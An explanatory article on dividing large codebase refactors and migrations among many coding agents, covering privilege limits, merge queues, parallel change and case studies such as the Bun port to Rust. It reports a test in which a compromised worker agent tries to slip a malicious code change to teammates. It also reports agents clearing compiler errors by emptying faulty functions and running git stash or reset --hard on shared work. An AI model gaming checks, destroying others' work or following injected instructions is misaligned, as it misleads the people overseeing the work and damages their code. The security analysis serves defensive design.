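The artifact team also finished 16.5 percent sooner than the team with free messages and 24.9 percent sooner than the team with an integrating agent, though it used 46 percent more tokens than a single agent. Its advantage over a single agent almost disappeared with Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models tested, where it scored 0.70 to the single agent's 0.71 on one benchmark and 0.68 to 0.65 on another. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when one agent is already good at the job. When Xue and colleagues let the lead agent choose the size of the team, it gave 39 of 104 projects to a single worker. On those projects, one worker did as well as three and took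 46 percent less time.

The protocol also had a security benefit. In 20 attacks, Xue and colleagues had a compromised worker try to pass a malicious code change to its teammates as a compatibility requirement. With free messages, the instruction reached another worker in 19 cases, and a worker adopted the change in 8. With artifacts only, it reached none, because the compromised worker tried to send a message and had no way to do so. But a finding in a knowledge artifact is also text, and the harness delivers it to the workers editing the relevant code. Xue and colleagues did not test attacks through artifacts or shared code, and they warn against treating the protocol as a defence against them. Their workers also shared one workspace, so the experiment did not test narrow write access.

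### One writer or many

Companies that build agents have disagreed publicly about whether several agents should write code at once. In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, its two principles are that agents need the full record of one another's work, not just a message describing their part, and that every action involves unstated decisions, such as how to handle style or unusual cases, which parallel agents will make differently. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compares dividing a task among agents to a game of telephone.

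The next day Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a multi-agent system that worked. A lead agent plans a search and creates subagents, which look into different parts of the question in parallel and return condensed findings. On an internal test of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

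Anthropic found that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Part of the team's improvement may come from those extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, and Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to using enough tokens. That would fit Kim and colleagues' equal-budget comparison, in which teams with an orchestrator gained almost nothing on a related benchmark.

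The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic also wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly be done in parallel than research does. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points to the underlying difference, which is that research subagents do not change anything they share, while coding agents working on one repository can interfere with one another's edits.

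In April 2026, Yan revised the advice. Cognition now recommends designs in which extra "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes the changes while others read, review and advise. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes how the company does this. A reviewing agent starts with only the proposed changes, without the coding agent's context, and looks up whatever else it needs. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58 percent of them severe. According to Yan, models reason worse as their context fills up, so a fresh reviewer notices things that the coding agent misses after hours of work. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which reports to act on. For reviewers, at least, this partly reverses the 2025 principle that agents should share everything.

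Cognition also offers a manager that divides a large job among several Devins, each on its own virtual machine. These agents write at the same time, but to separate copies, and someone has to combine the results. The single-writer rule therefore seems to apply to each piece of work, not to a whole migration.

Both companies sell agents, and Anthropic also sells the tokens they use. *Building Effective AI Agents*, Anthropic's guide for business customers, repeats the 90.2 percent figure as a result about complex tasks with several independent directions, without mentioning that it came from a single test on research tasks. The guide does advise against parallel agents when they cannot reliably coordinate changes to something they share. In *Genie lessons nobody wants agents*, Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting test-driven development, reports that he has never managed to run two agents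 on one codebase "without my head exploding".

Having one writer makes the code more consistent, but it does not limit privilege. A model that makes all the logging edits itself has the 160,000 file-minutes of exposure that splitting was meant to avoid, and it takes advice from agents that have read untrusted files. Using a short program as the writer can provide both consistency and limited privilege, but such a program is enough only for the logging edits, not for a bug fix.

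### What the composer has to hold

Whatever combines the workers' results needs access to all of them. The options differ in how dangerous that access is.

| Way of composing | Main cost | Privilege of the composer | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic text merge | Seconds of computing | Write access to every changed file, held by a program | Every semantic conflict |
| Integrating agent | Tokens to read and repair all the parts | Read and write access to everything, usually with a shell, held by a model | Conflicts the model overlooks, and injected instructions |
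| Many readers, one writer | Loss of parallel writing | Write access to every file in the job, usually held by a model | The writer's own mistakes, and bad advice |
| Program that runs the compiler and tests before merging | Time to run the tests | Write access to the main copy, held by a program | Conflicts the tests do not cover |

An integrating agent can use the most tokens of the four. In Xue and colleagues' version, each worker had its own copy of the project, and a manager merged the copies one at a time, running tests before accepting each. With Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark, this version used 18.6 million tokens per project and scored slightly lower than a single agent, which used 7.1 million. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, an agent that merged two halves of a class did no better than one that wrote the class from scratch.

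A merging program can hold broad privileges more safely than a model because, like OpenSSH's monitor, it treats its input as data and can be short enough for people to check. It copies an injected comment along with everything else, whereas a model might follow instructions in it. The program also does the same thing every time it gets the same input.

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related argument based on reliability. A model told to summarise eight web pages may fetch one twice, skip another or stop early, while a loop in ordinary code visits each page once. They propose using code to combine the results too. In their example, a program starts one reviewing agent per changed file, then removes duplicate findings and sorts the rest by severity. If an agent fails, the program can try again or record that the file was not reviewed. They accept that a model may be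 better than code at directing open-ended exploration, where nobody knows the steps beforehand.

Software teams already have a suitable program called a merge queue. It lines up finished edits, adds each one to the latest combined code, runs the compiler and tests, and accepts the edit only if they pass. It would catch the `find_customer` conflict if any test ran the new caller against the real function. It cannot repair the conflict, so it returns the edit. A worker then needs a new grant covering `customers.py` and `billing.py`, which is still far narrower than an integrating agent's access to everything.

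Because the tests run code that workers wrote, the queue should be two processes. One runs the tests in a sandbox, without credentials or a network connection, and reports whether they passed. The other holds the credential for changing the main copy and never runs the project's code. Workers must also not be allowed to change the tests or the queue's settings, because they could weaken the check to get a bad edit accepted.

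Testing also takes time. If the tests take ten minutes, checking 400 edits one after another takes 4,000 minutes, or almost three days. Testing them in groups of 20 takes only 200 minutes if every group passes. When one bad edit makes a group fail, testing half the group, then half of the failing half, and so on finds it in about five more runs. This search can fail if two edits fail only in combination, because each half may pass by itself. A method in course slides from UT Austin then tests every pair, which could take almost 32 hours for the 190 pairs in a group of 20. If the queue had tested the edits one at a time, it would have rejected the later of the two immediately.

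Human review can limit speed more than tests do. Osmani argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that when a person must review every change, the system moves only as fast as that person, and adding agents only lengthens the queue. At three minutes each, 400 edits take 20 hours to review, no matter how many agents wrote them.

### Paying 1,200 agents to read the rules

Splitting also means explaining the job many times. Suppose the logging project has a rulebook of 5,000 tokens that defines the four severity levels and deals with awkward cases such as retries. Each of the 400 workers reads it, and so do two reviewers per worker:

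400 × (1 + 2) × 5,000 = 6,000,000 tokens

The team uses these 6 million tokens before anyone changes a line. The real figure is higher because a model normally receives its whole context again on every turn. If each agent takes ten turns, the models process the rulebook 12,000 times, for a total of 60 million tokens.

Caching makes most of this cheaper. The provider stores the model's work on the start of a prompt and charges less when another request begins with the same text. For Claude Opus 4.8, Mraz and colleagues list prices from $0.50 to $25 per million tokens, and the lowest is presumably for reading cached text. If new input costs ten times as much, or $5 per million, 60 million tokens of rulebook cost $300 without caching and a little over $30 with it. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of 20 hours of a programmer's time.

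The saving depends on starting every prompt with identical rulebook text and putting the file's name and contents after it. Stored text also expires, and if all 1,200 agents start at once, there may be nothing stored yet for them to use. Ronacher (2025), writing about building agents, notes that providers handle caching very differently, and that Anthropic charges for it and leaves developers to manage it.

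The other way to save tokens is to give each worker more files. With *b* files per worker and one minute per file, and counting the rulebook once per agent,

tokens = 6,000,000 / *b*

exposure = 400 × *b* file-minutes

so every saving in tokens brings an equal increase in exposure.

| Files per worker | Workers and reviewers | Tokens spent on the rulebook | Exposure in file-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
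| 1 | 1,200 | 6,000,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 240 | 1,200,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 300,000 | 8,000 |
| 400 | 3 | 15,000 | 160,000 |

The reviewers add nothing to the last column because they cannot write. Wider batches also give an injected comment more files to affect. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, caching with one file per worker costs about the same as batches of ten without caching, and exposes a tenth as many files to an injected comment. A team that wants to spend less on instructions should try caching before it widens the grants. Larger batches make more sense for files that depend on one another, such as `customers.py` and `billing.py`, because a single worker would have seen both sides of the change.

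## How a codebase-wide change is cut into steps

The logging change looks hard to split because all 400 files call the same function. Once `log(msg)` becomes `log(level, msg)`, every existing call passes one argument to a function that needs two. A compiler would reject the program. Python, which checks arguments only when a call runs, would start the program and fail at the first log call. The project works again only after the last caller has changed, which seems to force all 400 edits into one commit by one author with write access to everything. Any refactor (a change to code's structure that should preserve its behaviour) has this problem if it alters something that many files use.

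Large commits are also risky in themselves. *Codebase Refactoring (with help from Go)*, an article by the developers of the Go programming language based on a 2016 talk, describes a common failure in which one developer adds a call in the old form while another is preparing the commit. This is a semantic conflict like the one over `find_customer`, so the merge succeeds and the program breaks. The more callers there are, the longer the preparation takes. When Go's developers moved one data type to a different package in 2009, they moved two files and had to repair 43 others. Inside Google, repairs have outweighed the original change by more than 1,000 to one.

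### Expand, migrate, contract

The usual solution is to make the old and new forms work side by side for a while. Programmers call this parallel change, or expand, migrate, contract. Gioia and Santos, in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, credit the idea to Joshua Kerievsky and trace it to a 2010 talk. In the logging example, the phases are:

1. *Expand.* Change `log` so that it accepts both forms.
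2. *Migrate.* Convert the callers one file at a time. The program keeps working after every edit.
3. *Contract.* Once no old calls remain, remove support for the old form.

After the first phase, the function might look like this:

```
def log(*args):
    if len(args) == 1:          # old form: log(msg)
        level, msg = "unset", args[0]
    else:                       # new form: log(level, msg)
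        level, msg = args
    write_record(level, msg)
```

The old form has to keep working exactly as before, but this version breaks callers that name the argument, as in `log(msg="Payment failed")`. The expand step needs more care than any of the 400 edits that follow because a mistake in it can affect every file at once.

Parallel change also solves the earlier problem with `log_payment(msg)`, whose callers are in files that the worker on `billing.py` cannot edit. The worker can make `log_payment` accept both forms. Updating the callers then becomes a second, smaller migration.

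Sometimes the programming language makes the expand phase impossible. The developers of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, wanted to move a data type to a new package. Go, the language they used, could not yet give one type two names, so code that used the old name could not accept values with the new one. The Go article concludes that they had to either change everything at once or break all the code that used the type. Go's own developers had worked around the same problem with their error type through a temporary hack in the compiler. Go now allows a type to have a second name.

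### What each step needs

The table shows the privileges for each step of the logging change, assuming that the packages the tests need are already installed.

| Step | Reads | Writes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand `log` | The logging module and examples of how callers use it | The logging module | Nothing |
| Find the callers | All 400 files | A list of calls | A search program |
| Migrate one file | That file, and any facts it needs about others | Severity words in that file's `log` calls | Nothing |
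| Test an edit | The repository with the edit applied | A temporary folder | The tests that the edit could affect |
| Merge an edit | The edit and its test result | The main copy | Nothing from the project |
| Look for leftover calls | All 400 files | A report | A search program |
| Contract `log` | The logging module and the report | The logging module | Nothing |

No step needs a network connection, and only the merging program can write to the main copy. But three parts of the job stay broad.

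Finding the callers requires read access to the whole codebase. A text search for `log(` also finds `math.log(`, and it misses calls made through another name, such as `record("Payment failed")` after `record = log`. Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes* that Google uses an index called Kythe, which links each function to its callers. Models are less dependable at this. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 70 refactoring tasks and found that even the best model often failed to edit some of the necessary files.

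In *RefactorPlatform*, Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues (2026) tested search tools on 100 refactoring tasks with Qwen3.6-flash, a mid-range model. The model completed 86 percent of tasks when the search index divided the code into complete units such as functions, but only 57 percent when the index divided it at arbitrary points. Without an index, it completed 71 to 73 percent, so a badly divided index was worse than none. When the model could delegate to subagents, it completed 66 percent, all of which the single agent with the better index also completed. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results give some reason to have one read-only step find the callers of the code being changed and pass the list to later steps.

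The final deletion writes to one file for perhaps a minute, so it adds only one file-minute to the exposure, but its effect is broad because it breaks every caller that the search missed. Any record that the expanded function logs with the level "unset" comes from a call that nobody has converted. A team could wait to make the deletion until those records stop appearing, allowing for jobs that run only once a month. Old calls can also come back. Wright notes that programmers copy existing examples or submit work they began before the migration, so Google's review tools flag new uses of the old form. In the logging example, the merging program could reject any edit that adds a one-argument call.

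Testing is the third broad part. An edit to `billing.py` can affect only the tests that depend on that file, directly or indirectly. An edit to `log` can affect nearly every test, so the expand and contract steps both need a full test run.

### How Google divides work and approval

Google keeps most of its code in one repository, which held about 2 billion lines in 2015. Its engineers gave up making sweeping changes in single commits long ago. Wright describes what they do instead:

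1. The author of a change explains it in a short document to a group of about a dozen experienced engineers, who advise on it and approve it.
2. A program generates the edits, all at once if they are not too many for the version-control system.
3. A tool called Rosie cuts the result into smaller changes, called shards, along the boundaries between projects and between owners.
4. Rosie tests each shard, sends it to a reviewer and submits it separately from the others.

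This procedure splits the approval as well as the work. Henderson writes in *Software Engineering at Google* that almost any engineer can read any code and propose changes to it, but only the listed owners of a part of the repository can approve changes to that part. An engineer can therefore propose a change to thousands of files without having authority over them.

The same arrangement would suit agents. An orchestrator could propose all 400 logging edits without write access, and the merging program would submit only those an owner had approved.

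Google's code owners came to trust these changes so much that many gave them only a cursory review. Google now sends a shard to its owners only when their knowledge of the code matters. The rest go to a "global approver", who can approve changes anywhere in the repository. Software approves the shards that match the expected pattern, and the approver examines the exceptions. This gives one person very broad authority, but checking every edit against a pattern may well catch more mistakes than a cursory review by an owner. For the logging change, a program could check the form of every edit, but somebody who knows the code would still have to judge whether each severity is right.

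Google also saves time by testing shards together. Let *T*ᵢ be the tests that shard *i* could affect. Google first runs all of them once:

*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₙ

If *F* is the set of tests that fail, each shard then needs only the tests in

*T*ᵢ ∩ *F*

If three tests fail in the logging example, the team reruns only those three, and only for the files that could affect them. This shortcut would miss a test that fails with one shard alone but passes with all the shards applied.

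Google trusts this process because programs generate the edits, and most of the edits barely change what the code does. Its tools even ignore tests that have recently given inconsistent results, because engineers trust the generated edits more than those tests. There is not yet the same basis for trusting edits that a model writes separately for each file.

### Putting the steps in order

The logging edits can happen in any order, because the expanded `log` accepts calls from both converted and unconverted files. Order matters when old and new code don't work together as easily. For example, a team can translate a Java program to Kotlin gradually, because files in both languages can run in one program, but a translated file may not work with the untranslated files around it.

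Chand, Pretschner and colleagues (2026), in *DepWareTrans*, use a dependency graph to choose the order:

1. A program draws an arrow from each file to every file it depends on.
2. It finds circular dependencies, in which files depend on one another directly or through other files, and treats each such group as one unit. With the circles gone, the program can place every unit after the units it depends on.
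3. It collects the units into batches of at most 25 files.
4. A model translates a batch once everything the batch depends on is ready.
5. The program rebuilds the whole repository and runs all the tests. It returns any errors to the model until the batch passes.

With *B* for the files in a batch, deps(*B*) for the files they depend on, and *M* for the files already translated, a batch is ready when

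deps(*B*) ⊆ *M* ∪ *B*

Suppose `billing.py` uses `customers.py`, while `customers.py` and `accounts.py` use each other. One worker gets `customers.py` and `accounts.py` together, and `billing.py` follows.

Chand and colleagues tested the method on a time-tracking application with 51,000 lines in 1,470 files. When GPT-5.3 Codex translated one file at a time, with up to ten attempts per file, only 9.4 percent of the files passed the tests. Almost all the errors were references to names that the compiler could not find. When the model translated files in batches but could not fix errors, 7.8 percent of the batches passed. When it could also make repeated repairs, all the batches passed. These batches had no limit on attempts, which gave them an advantage over the single files, but 98 percent passed within eight rounds of repair.

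Files that depend on one another in a circle belong in the same batch, but a batch can hold at most 25 files because a model can handle only so much text. The method has to split any larger circle, and it loses some of its protection when it does. Even a worker with 25 files can write to less than 2 percent of this application. It reads those files in full and only selected details of the others, such as function signatures, which give a function's name, inputs and output.

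The amount of reading can still grow as the job proceeds. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026) describes a land-surface model with 76 modules and no circular dependencies. One module late in the order has 1,511 lines, and translating it requires up to 40 signatures from earlier modules. Files that much of the codebase depends on may need to be split before migration. In a smaller repository, Chand and colleagues' method failed on a single class of about 3,000 lines that was used throughout the project.

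### Generated files and untested behaviour

Some files should not get a worker, because a program generates them and will overwrite any edit the next time it runs. `go fix`, a tool that updates old Go code, discards its own edits to such files. *Using go fix to modernize Go code* (Donovan, 2026) explains that the correction belongs in the generator. Write access to a generator is a broad privilege even if it is one small file, since whoever can change it can change everything it produces.

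The code generator may also be in a repository that the change doesn't cover. When Go's developers moved their data type in 2009, a generator in Google's separate repository still produced code with the old name. The developers kept the old name working with a small piece of code, which they later removed.

Gaps in the tests are a more common problem. Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models with a minimal harness. Each passed the tests on 60 to 80 percent of the refactoring tasks, but none completed more than 38.6 percent when another model also checked requirements such as removing old code. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but never contracted the code by removing the two old ones.

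A team can write the missing tests first, in a separate step with write access only to the test files. Those tests need checking too, and breaking the code on purpose is an easy way to find ones that pass when they should fail. Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the body of a mail-handling function with `return 0`, and the tests that GPT-5.4 had written for it still passed, because they covered a case where the correct answer was 0.

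In the logging example, the models decide only the severity level of each message, which is probably the part of the change with the fewest tests. Few projects check these levels, so the whole suite could pass with every level wrong, and a person would have to look at a sample.

### Which refactors split well

Refactors differ in how much somebody must know before dividing them.

| Kind of change | Example | How it splits | What stays broad |
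|---|---|---|---|
| The same simple edit in many files | Adding type annotations to a Python program | One file per worker, in any order | Finding the places to edit |
| Edits with a dependency order | Translating the time-tracking application into Kotlin | Batches of related files | Rebuilding and testing everything after each batch |
| A change to a rule that many modules silently rely on | Changing how C++ sorts equal items | One affected place at a time | Discovering which code relies on the rule |
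| A redesign | Rearranging Go's basic packages | Into steps, once somebody has chosen the design | Choosing the design |

Adding type annotations, which state what kind of data a function takes and returns, is easy to split into steps because a half-annotated program still runs. Brennan (2025), in *Automating Massive Refactors with Parallel Agents*, recommends going file by file for such work and analysing dependencies for other changes. The size of a change matters less when the edits are simple. Agents in *SWE Atlas* generally did worse as refactors got larger, but their scores rose slightly on the largest tasks, many of which were mass renames.

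Hidden reliance on a rule is much harder to deal with. C++'s standard sort function does not promise any particular order for items that compare as equal, such as two customers with the same surname. When Google wanted a faster version, engineers had to find the code that still depended on the old order. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes how they made the function shuffle its input before sorting in test builds, so the order of equal items varied. They ran all of Google's tests dozens of times and found a couple of thousand that depended on the order. Fixing them took about a year. They could hardly automate the work because they could not tell whether a changed result was acceptable to the people who used it.

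The logging change may have a similar hidden dependency. A monitoring program outside the repository might read the log files and require each line to begin with the time. If the severity now comes first, that program stops working, and no search of the 400 files would have revealed the dependency.

A redesign can't be divided until somebody has seen the whole problem. Before Go's first stable version, nearly every package imported the operating-system package, `os`, to get its error type. The `time` package did too, and Go forbids circular imports, so `os` could not use `time` and had to store file times as plain numbers. The developers solved this by building the error type into the language. A worker that could see only `os` could not have found that solution.

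*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents carry out a given design and how well they choose one themselves, using 100 large refactors from open-source projects. The best agent scored 69.6 percent when given a detailed description of the change and 7.9 percent when given only a short phrase naming the area to improve. The score measures agreement with what the original developers did, so a good alternative design could score badly. Asking agents to propose a plan before implementing it improved the results. A read-only agent could write the proposals, and a person could choose one before any agent receives write access.

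### When a script is enough

If the correct edit follows from fixed rules, an ordinary program can do the job better than one agent or many. Donovan (2026), in *//go:fix inline and the source-level inliner*, describes a Go tool for such cases. A developer rewrites the old function so that it calls the new one, and marks it with a comment. For a Go version of the logging example, that would be:

```
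//go:fix inline
func Log(msg string) { LogLevel("info", msg) }
```

The tool then replaces each call to `Log` with the function's contents, so `Log("Payment failed")` becomes `LogLevel("info", "Payment failed")`. The new function needs a different name because Go does not allow two functions in a package to share one. Google has used the tool to prepare more than 18,000 sets of changes, and similar tools for other languages have removed millions of outdated calls.

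Scripts make mistakes too. If `add(x, y)` returns `y + x`, replacing `add(f(), g())` with `g() + f()` would run `g` before `f`, which matters if one affects the other. Go's tool keeps the original order unless it can prove that the order makes no difference, and it refuses some replacements. Precautions like these take about 7,000 lines of code. Go's developers still had to withdraw another automatic edit because it changed how programs handled some empty lists. But a team that finds such a mistake can correct the script and run it again, and reviewers can concentrate on one program instead of 400 separately written edits. Wright's rule of thumb is that an engineer with more than 500 edits to make usually saves time by learning Google's tools instead of editing by hand.

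A script can also beat splitting on exposure. If it rewrites all 400 files in ten seconds, its exposure is

400 × 1/6 ≈ 67 file-minutes

That is a sixth of the total for 400 workers with a minute each, and an injected comment can't influence a model because none is used.

The script above labels every message "info". A better script could apply a few rules, such as marking messages in error-handling code as errors, and leave a placeholder wherever the rules don't determine the label. If placeholders remained in 60 files, the team would need only 60 workers.

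## What happened when agents did codebase-wide migrations

Agents have now carried out several migrations far larger than the logging change. The most fully described is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the main account of the port. It comes from the company that sells the model used, because Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5.

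Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Up to 64 agents at a time translated it to Rust in 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

Sumner had the agents write the whole Rust version on a separate branch rather than replace the files gradually. Nothing ran there until they had translated every file and fixed the compiler errors. Keeping both versions working together, as in expand, migrate, contract, would have required temporary code to connect them. He also asked for a literal translation that kept the old structure, which made the job much easier to split because a worker could follow the original file without making design decisions.

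### A rulebook and a trial

Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a rulebook of about 600 lines, parts of which appear in Gergely's newsletter *The Pulse*. One rule bans Rust's standard functions for files and networking, because Bun has its own. Another requires workers to leave a marked note wherever they had to rearrange the code to suit Rust. Rules like these settle in advance the kind of choice that Chacón Sartori's pairs of agents disagreed on, such as whether to store data in lists or dictionaries.

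Some of the facts needed to translate a file were spread across many files. Rust's compiler has to determine how long each piece of memory stays in use, and Zig code often doesn't state this. Agents therefore traced every field of every data structure through the codebase and proposed a lifetime for each. Two reviewers checked each proposal, and the results went into a table that all the later workers could rely on when translating individual files.

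Sumner first tried the process on three files. In his account, one agent translated each file, two reviewers compared the translation with the original and the rulebook, and another agent applied their corrections. Anthropic's July 2026 guide, *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, describes the trial differently. One agent translated the files using the rulebook, another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. According to the guide, the trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have affected all 1,448 files. The guide recommends discarding the trial translations because their purpose is to improve the rules.

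### Reviewers and queues

The full translation used the same division of roles as Sumner's trial. Each reviewer worked in a new context, saw only the proposed change and none of the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the translated code asked a library to close a connection to another process. The library finishes closing such connections slightly later, but the Rust code would have freed the memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer found the mistake.

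The next list of tasks came from compiler errors. A workflow ran the compiler on each of about 100 parts of the program and saved the errors, about 16,000 in total, grouped by file. Sixteen teams worked through the list, each with one agent to write fixes, two to review them and one to apply the corrections. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

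The agents then worked through the failing tests in the same way. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against both versions. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files, which made about 1.39 million checks. After the agents did a round of repairs on their rented cloud server, 972 test files still failed on the project's test servers, but two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

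### What the Bun agents were allowed to do

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to interfere with one another. They shared a working copy, the folder where Git keeps the current version of the files, so a Git command run by one agent could affect the others' work. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes. Others ran `git stash pop`, which restores stashed changes, and `git reset --hard`, which deletes uncommitted ones.

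Giving each agent its own working copy would have prevented this, but the disk was too small, so Sumner had the instructions changed instead. Under the new instructions, the agents could use Git only to commit specific files and could not build the program or run other slow commands. He later split the agents across four working copies, 16 to each.

| Step | Limit on the agents | What imposed it |
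|---|---|---|
| Translate a file | Commit specific files only, and run no builds | Instructions |
| Review a change | See only the change | A separate context |
| Fix compiler errors | Work from the saved list, with no builds, and no Git until the end | Instructions |
| Run the tests | Capped memory and processor time, and separated processes | The operating system |

Some of the tests use up all the network connections a machine allows, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Telling a model to be careful doesn't restrict the test programs it starts, so Sumner used a Linux tool to limit memory and processor time. He mentions no limit on disk space, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times.

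All these limits were there to prevent collisions and overload, not attacks. The agents still had a shell. They also uploaded their own commits, which requires a network connection and a credential. Sumner describes nothing that would have stopped an agent from changing another agent's file. If each of the 64 agents could write to all 1,448 source files in its working copy, their exposure grew by

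64 × 1,448 = 92,672 file-minutes per minute.

With one file each, it would have grown by 64.

The port is still useful evidence for the first premise, that a broad job can be split into steps that each need fewer privileges than the whole job. Agents translated half a million lines under instructions that allowed very little, and a harness could have enforced most of those limits. The port doesn't show that narrow privileges protected anything, because the agents kept wide privileges and nobody is known to have attacked them.

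The collisions also show an advantage of listing what a worker may do instead of what it may not. Sumner banned `git stash` only after seeing it cause trouble. A grant that allowed only reading the original file, writing its translation and committing the result would have blocked the command even if nobody had foreseen the problem.

### The cost of the port and its mistakes

The port used 690 million tokens of output, 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 72 billion tokens of cached input. About 92 percent of the input therefore came from the cache. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, as in the earlier rulebook example, caching cut the cost of input to about a sixth:

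(5.9 + 72/10) / (5.9 + 72) ≈ 0.17

This was the main reason it was affordable to repeat the same rules to many workers. The total came to about 31 cents per line of the original program.

Splitting the work saved time. If all 64 agents had been busy throughout, their work would have taken one agent 704 days, although a single agent would not have needed to do all of it.

By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, Zig's `assert(f())` always calls `f`, while Rust's `debug_assert!(f())` leaves the call out of the version that users receive. A reviewer could easily miss this difference. Bun's page-reloading feature relied on a call inside one of these checks, so it worked for Bun's developers but failed for some users.

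Another regression came from a poor handover between steps. A worker that did not have the correct size for a block of memory wrote in 64 and left a comment that a later phase should supply the real value, but none did. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Splitting a job creates many such notes, and a short script could block the merge while any remain. In Anthropic's guide, workers mark whatever they cannot translate confidently with a standard tag, which would make this check easy.

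The 11 days also end at the merge. The first stable release came 98 days after that, on 20 August. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains that Sumner had announced the release for 7 July and then repeatedly postponed it, and that the project had more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting. The port may not be the main cause of the delay, since the release also included many new features and, according to its announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), fixes for more than 2,900 issues. Anthropic had been using the Rust version in its coding agent, Claude Code, since June.

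### One process that builds

Anthropic's guide describes a second port, in which Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of the company's product groups, used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The new version had a new design, so reviewers could not compare it with the old one line by line. Krieger ran the whole migration three times, throwing away the code from the first two runs but keeping what he had learned about the rules and the process.

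He had no test suite that would work on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic tasks on each and compared the results. Agents fixed the differences until all seven matched. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it on four consecutive nights, fixing what failed, so the checking took longer than the weekend spent on translation.

The guide's most useful advice about privilege is to let only one process rebuild the program. Agents that fix failing tests write patches, and this process collects several of them, builds once, reruns the affected tests and returns the results. This resembles the earlier proposal that no party should both write and run the same code. Anthropic recommends it to save time, because a Rust build takes minutes and dozens of agents would otherwise each start their own. To make it a security boundary as well, a team would have to take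 away the agents' shells and run the builds in a sandbox without credentials.

The orchestrator's job of handing out work doesn't need a model either. A script finds files that have no translation on disk and puts them into batches, so a stopped migration can resume where it left off.

The guide also recommends checking that the tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy before relying on them. It advises devoting most of the human time to the rules and the trial, and using cheaper models for the bulk of the translation, for which Krieger used Claude Sonnet. Kim and colleagues found that teams with weaker workers did worse on web searches, but a translator with a good rulebook has fewer decisions to make than a searcher.

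### Narrower workers at Bloomberg, Spotify and Google

Other companies enforced tighter limits. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns in early 2026 that covered about 8,600 repositories. One changed how Python programs are packaged for installation. An agent worked on each repository in a separate container without network access, and the harness kept it inside the repository's folder.

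The agent still needed outside information, such as which version of a library was running in production. Ordinary programs gathered this from 12 sources, including production logs, and put the relevant parts in the prompt, so the agent had the information without having access to the logs.

The other campaign moved C++ projects from Bloomberg's own build system to CMake, a widely used one. The model only read the old build file and returned a structured list of its contents. Software checked the list and used templates to write the new file. One group of 1,877 projects was so uniform that a program could convert them without a model.

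In both campaigns, ordinary software checked the results before the pipeline opened a pull request, a proposed change for a repository's owners to review. The table shows the status of the pull requests after at least two months.

| | Python packaging | C++ build files |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 294 | 2,039 |
| Merged | 10.5% | 34.2% |
| Rejected | 21.8% | 8.1% |
| No decision | 67.7% | 57.7% |

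Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to testing. The pipeline compiled each C++ project and ran its tests first, so reviewers received a change that was already known to work. The Python checks could miss serious mistakes. For example, Python code that imports `PIL` needs the `pillow` package. A program that listed the wrong package would pass the checks and fail only when somebody used it, so owners had to deploy the change to find out whether it worked.

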